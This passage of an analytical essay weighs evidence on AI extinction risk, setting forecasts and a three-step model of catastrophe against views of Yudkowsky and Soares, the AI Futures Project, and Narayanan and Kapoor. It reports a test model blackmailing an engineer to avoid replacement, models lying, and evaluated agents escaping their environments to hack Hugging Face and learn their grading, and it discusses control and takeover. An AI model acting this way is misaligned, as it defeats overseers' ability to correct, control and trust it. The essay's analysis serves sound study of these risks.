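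The AI models' higher figures deserve some weight, because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's general test of forecasting skill. They don't deserve much, though, because that test covers ordinary events, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year. The models also disagree with each other, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

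### Should the surprise about progress change estimates of extinction?

One answer is yes, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Optimists and pessimists on the expert panel agreed on this, and the panel's estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. An expert who started at 5 percent and became certain of rapid progress would move to 10 percent. The sceptics of 2023 have a separate reason to raise their estimates, since many of them assumed dangerous AI would arrive after 2100. If half the harm they expected in the twenty-second century came before 2100, their estimate for the wider set of harms this century would rise from 7.6 to 13.6 percent.

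The general rule that the world changes slowly is a weaker basis for a low estimate of extinction risk because it has recently failed several times in the case of AI.

The other answer is that the errors concern the technology claim, which these forecasters had mostly accepted already. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance by 2100. Raising that to 100 percent, with nothing else changed, would lift their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.12 to 0.13 percent. In 2023, neither group expected to become much more worried if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate would even have been slightly lower than if AI had failed. They expected to learn little about what an AI would want from its mathematical ability.

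As far as anyone can measure, being right about AI progress does not make someone a better judge of extinction risk. Among the tournament's participants, the correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risk was close to zero. If accuracy does help a little, the experts deserve more weight, because they gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, a likelihood ratio of about 3 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but the results were not independent, since one general speed-up lay behind them all. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have averaged their estimates of extinction to 1.7 percent. Trusting the experts three times as much raises the estimate to 2.3 percent, and trusting them completely raises it only to 3 percent.

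The case for raising extinction forecasts in response to faster AI progress is stronger than the case for leaving them unchanged, but it supports only a modest increase, roughly a doubling for most forecasters. A sceptic who had thought powerful AI was a century away should raise their forecast by more. A sceptic who had always expected powerful AI, but doubts that it would try to kill anyone, has learned little about extinction from an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics.

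## Which evidence about AI bears on catastrophe

A gold medal in mathematics is evidence that an AI system is capable, but several other things would have to happen before such a system could end humanity, and people who warn of extinction do not always name them. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides risk into the hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. In the case of extinction, every human life is exposed, but people usually describe the hazard only as "AI", a word Benthall finds far too imprecise for the subject.

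A more precise account has three steps:

1. An AI system acquires aims that conflict with human survival, or people direct it to kill on that scale.
2. The system, or the people using it, gains the means to do so.
3. Human efforts to prevent the attack, stop it or survive it all fail.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories, comes to see the remaining people as an obstacle, and kills them with biological weapons that nobody notices in time. Pinker quotes this passage.

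The probability of this kind of catastrophe is a product:

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

If someone gives the three steps probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent, the total is 2 percent. Learning that AI will certainly gain the means would double the total to 4 percent. Evidence that raised the chance of lethal aims from 10 to 50 percent would raise the total to 10 percent. Evidence about a step can multiply the total by at most 1 divided by the probability the person already gives that step, so it can raise the total most at the step they consider least likely.

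Even people who think disaster could come soon estimate the steps towards it separately. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026. In a podcast interview, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). If a takeover requires AI that powerful, the two figures imply roughly a 30 percent chance of a takeover if such AI exists. A takeover would also not necessarily lead to extinction.

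### Four positions on the three steps

Yudkowsky and Soares think all three steps follow from the kind of thing AI is. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, and the system could end up with any drives that produce the right behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise want strange things, could get more of them by using the resources that keep people alive, and would be able to take those resources. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* makes a similar argument and adds that a superhuman agent would not need malice, since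 even slightly wrong goals could lead it to reshape the world in ways that kill people.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account of training is better evidence that AI systems will have imperfect goals than that those goals will be lethal. People invented sweeteners that satisfy an evolved taste for sugar without supplying its energy, but most people still eat sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could use the whole planet to satisfy almost any leftover preference, and their argument depends heavily on this claim.

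The AI Futures Project shares much of this picture but does not think the ending is fixed. In another branch of its scenario, people survive, partly because a mediocre system for controlling AI gives them more time. Control here means limiting what an AI can do whatever its aims, for instance by monitoring it and restricting its access. The group thinks control works only while AI is close to human level. It compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence agency. Good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but an organisation that faces spies must also make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy.

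In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People who fear superintelligence assume that capable systems will inevitably become powerful, so they try to make the systems' aims safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may rise indefinitely, but they want to use audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs to stop it from turning into power.

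Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary commercial caution to filter out dangerous systems. They argue that if a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot stole them, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The AI Futures Project replied that companies are not so careful. In July 2025 the social network X updated its AI, Grok, which then declared itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept using it. A system that hid its aims would also pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals, while the model cannot do the same to them.

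In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that AI's effects may be both profound and unpredictable, after some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. They also separated their economic argument, that people will adopt AI slowly, from their safety argument, that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A reader can accept either argument without the other. In a footnote, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

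The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree about what kind of uncertainty surrounds catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. They contrast these risks with nuclear war, where more observation would do little to reduce the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more.

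The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument in this exchange, but both sides could also use the example of the asteroid YR4. Astronomers kept measuring it even though its risk was speculative.

The AI Futures Project's other comparison, to the coronavirus pandemic, is weaker. In March 2020 Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases, and "base-raters" doubted such an extreme outcome because the world rarely changes quickly. The growthers were right, but their curve counted infections, which doctors already knew could kill. The curves for AI measure abilities, and the dispute is about whether those abilities lead to deaths at all.

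In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior thinking gives less of an advantage over long periods, because chance events upset even brilliant plans. Similarly, a bigger computer improves tomorrow's weather forecast far more than next year's. They conclude that people who use AI tools for short tasks could compete with an AI that has long-term ambitions. Since 2022, AI agents have become able to work alone for hours, which weakens the picture of AI as a tool for short tasks but does not show that an AI would outplan people who have agents of their own. Barak and Edelman claim only that their views are more likely true than false, which leaves room for a large risk.

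Others reject a step outright. The computer scientist Cal Newport says that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligence (*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the idea of a machine with its own interests and goals to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate (*AI as Social Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

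### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each kind of evidence supports the technology claim and the three steps.

| Evidence | Technology claim | Lethal aims | Means | Failed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results in mathematics and science | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| AI speeding up AI research | Strong | None | Some | Some |
| Models that deceive or blackmail in tests | Weak | Some | None | None |
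| Agents that left their test environments | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Hacking ability that people could misuse | Some | None | Some | Weak |
| What companies have done about safety | None | None | None | Mixed |

**Mathematics and the speed of progress.** Someone worried by the Navier–Stokes result might say that a system able to outthink mathematicians could also outthink the people guarding it. A sceptic would answer that outthinking guards is a different task, because mathematics has exact rules, answers that a computer can check, and no opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between games and driving. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

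The sceptic's distinction has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A model has since matched superforecasters, which leaves little room for the forecasting half of that prediction to be right.

AI's progress at AI research bears more directly on catastrophe, because AI that improves AI could leave people less time to react. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects recursive self-improvement within a few years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes that OpenAI expects it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess is several months to several years. He fears that the resulting acceleration could soon lead to a catastrophic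 and irreversible loss of control.

A sceptic can accept that AI would speed up AI research and still argue, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* does, that self-improvement would not produce a superintelligence. On this view, the real obstacles, such as access to the physical world and the pace of institutions, lie outside the system. This argument is reasonable for hospitals and factories but less convincing for an AI laboratory, where the company that builds the system also decides how fast to use it. In either case, faster research is not evidence about what goals the resulting system would have.

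Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the *New York Times*, in remarks Prospect quoted in 2025, that researchers were "catching our AIs lying" and were fairly sure the systems knew they were lying. The best-known case of misbehaviour comes from a test in which Anthropic gave a model a job at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, then threatened to expose the affair.

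A worried reader sees a model that acquired a preference for its own survival without being asked to, as people like Yudkowsky had long predicted. Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that language models are instead "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are given and cannot judge whether it makes sense. On this account, the model resorted to blackmail because the story Anthropic gave it was heading that way.

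Archer and Suhendra also argue that the idea of a rogue superintelligence is self-contradictory, because a truly general intelligence would notice that a literal reading of its instructions was absurd. This addresses the fear that AI will misunderstand people, but not Yudkowsky and Soares's concern about a superintelligence that understands what people meant and has different goals. A system that merely continues a plot could also do real damage if someone connected it to real equipment. Still, Anthropic designed the test to leave the model few alternatives, so it is evidence that such behaviour can occur but poor evidence of how often it would.

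**Agents that left their test environments.** In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report on the incident and another by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic also had an incident of this kind.

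These incidents bear on more of the steps than any other evidence so far. The agents pursued something the company did not want, had the skill to get it, and got past the barriers meant to hold them. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and later groups coordinated to cheat and acquire resources. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) treats the break-in as a documented sign of losing control. In exercises the institute ran in 2025, the means of monitoring and responding to AI already lagged well behind the models.

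Many security specialists blame carelessness for the loss-of-control incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that these are mainly a security problem and that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they also say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI. The last point matters most, because the 2025 guide had located AI's risks in its deployment. They now say that control is not a solved problem and that it will keep up with AI only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

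Kapoor and Narayanan still count one prediction as confirmed. They had expected trouble to become visible while it was small, and these agents caused little serious harm and hid their traces badly. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion. But people mostly learn about the agents that hide badly, so we would expect a record of clumsy escapes even if more skilful agents had gone unnoticed. The record is still evidence against the idea that the first dangerous system will appear without any warning.

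Suppose that break-ins like these had an 80 percent chance of happening by 2026 if AI systems are on the way to acquiring lethal aims, and a 40 percent chance if they are not but companies are careless and reward agents for high scores. The likelihood ratio would be 2, so the incidents should raise an estimate of lethal aims from 1 percent to about 2 percent, or from 20 percent to about 33 percent. Breaking rules to get a better grade is different from aiming to kill people. An agent that kept working against its operators after they had removed any reward for doing so would be much stronger evidence.

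The term "loss of control" adds to the confusion. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI loss of control* that even people who write about the subject at length seldom first establish what control is. OpenAI temporarily lost control of a test, whereas Christiano fears a loss of control that nobody could reverse. The OpenAI event is a reason to worry more about an irreversible loss, but the shared name makes the two look more alike than they are.

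**Misuse.** Catastrophe through misuse requires people with murderous aims, and we need little new evidence that such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader prophesied the end of the world, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. The cult lacked the means to cause a catastrophe, so the question is how much AI could help such a group acquire them.

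So far the published evidence is mostly about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released a version of the model to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. By August, the company could no longer rule out that one of its systems had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest risk rating in its own rules (Bilge, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

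Narayanan and Kapoor expect safeguards inside a model to fail against determined attackers, since a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would instead put defences in email filters, software patches and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. AI helps with some of that work. By September 2026, however, they thought it plausible that better agents would shift the advantage in hacking towards attackers. Extinction is a far greater harm than a hacked network, and nobody has shown that one would lead to the other, though a worried reader could see this shift as a step towards catastrophe.

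Evidence about the third step, the human response, is mixed. Fortune reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Bilge, who writes for a campaign group, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Christiano does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

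A company's statements about AI risk are weak evidence, because it might make them whether or not it would act on them. Pausing development is stronger evidence because it costs money. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Companies do have motives for making their products sound powerful, but they also have motives for making them sound safe, so it is better to judge them by what they do.

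The technical response is just as unsettled. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds. If three each had a 30 percent chance and shared no assumptions, at least one would work about 66 percent of the time, though they probably share some. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, treats the problem as serious but sketches how engineers might solve it.

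### If the same property makes AI new and dangerous

Sorting the evidence this way assumes that evidence for the technology claim is separate from evidence for the outcome claim. A defender of the argument from novelty can deny that. If AI is unprecedented because it is a capable agent with aims of its own, and dangerous for the same reason, then evidence that it is new would also be evidence that it is dangerous. The journalist Derek Thompson makes a version of this point when he describes the case for superintelligence, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

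The objection is partly right. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that AI will become such an agent, and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the risk is 5 percent. Proof that AI had become such an agent would raise the risk to 25 percent without any separate evidence about catastrophe, but no higher. The 25 percent figure depends on whether the agent's aims are lethal, whether it gains the means to achieve them and whether people stop it. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the same technology leads to extinction in one ending and survival in another.

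How much the two claims share depends on what a person means by "unprecedented":

| What is unprecedented about AI | What this already includes | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can do everything people can, and do it better | Much of the means | Lethal aims, failed response |
| It improves itself | Much of the means, and less time to respond | Lethal aims, whether people can still stop it |
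| It is an agent with aims of its own | Part of the first step | Whether the aims are lethal, the means, failed response |
| It is an agent with aims that conflict with human survival | All of the first step | The means, failed response |
| It reorganises society | None of the steps | All of them |

The last row is close to Farrell and Shalizi's view and has nothing in common with extinction by a rogue machine. Most of the public evidence supports the sense in the first row. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the range of AI's abilities could set it apart from every earlier technology, and that whether its goals are aligned is an important but separate question. Alexander's argument that each GPT model is more intelligent than the last is also about ability.

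So the objection succeeds only for someone who already accepts a strong version of the claim that AI is unprecedented. Someone convinced by the Navier–Stokes proof has accepted only that AI can outperform mathematicians. An argument that then assumes they have accepted an agent with lethal aims changes the meaning of "unprecedented" partway through. The stronger claim needs its own evidence, such as the break-ins of 2026, and sceptics dispute it about as much as they dispute the danger.

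The same novelty can also support different fears. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI is a new kind of technology and concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. On that view, the danger comes from other countries and the remedy is to build faster.

The objection raises one more problem for people who want to set the historical record aside. Agents with conflicting aims have existed for a very long time, even if a machine with its own aims may be new. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, matches thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong with cases in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. The essay is meant to make the danger more believable, and it may well do so. But like the argument that first attempts usually fail, it relies on the historical record, which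 also includes cases that ended well.
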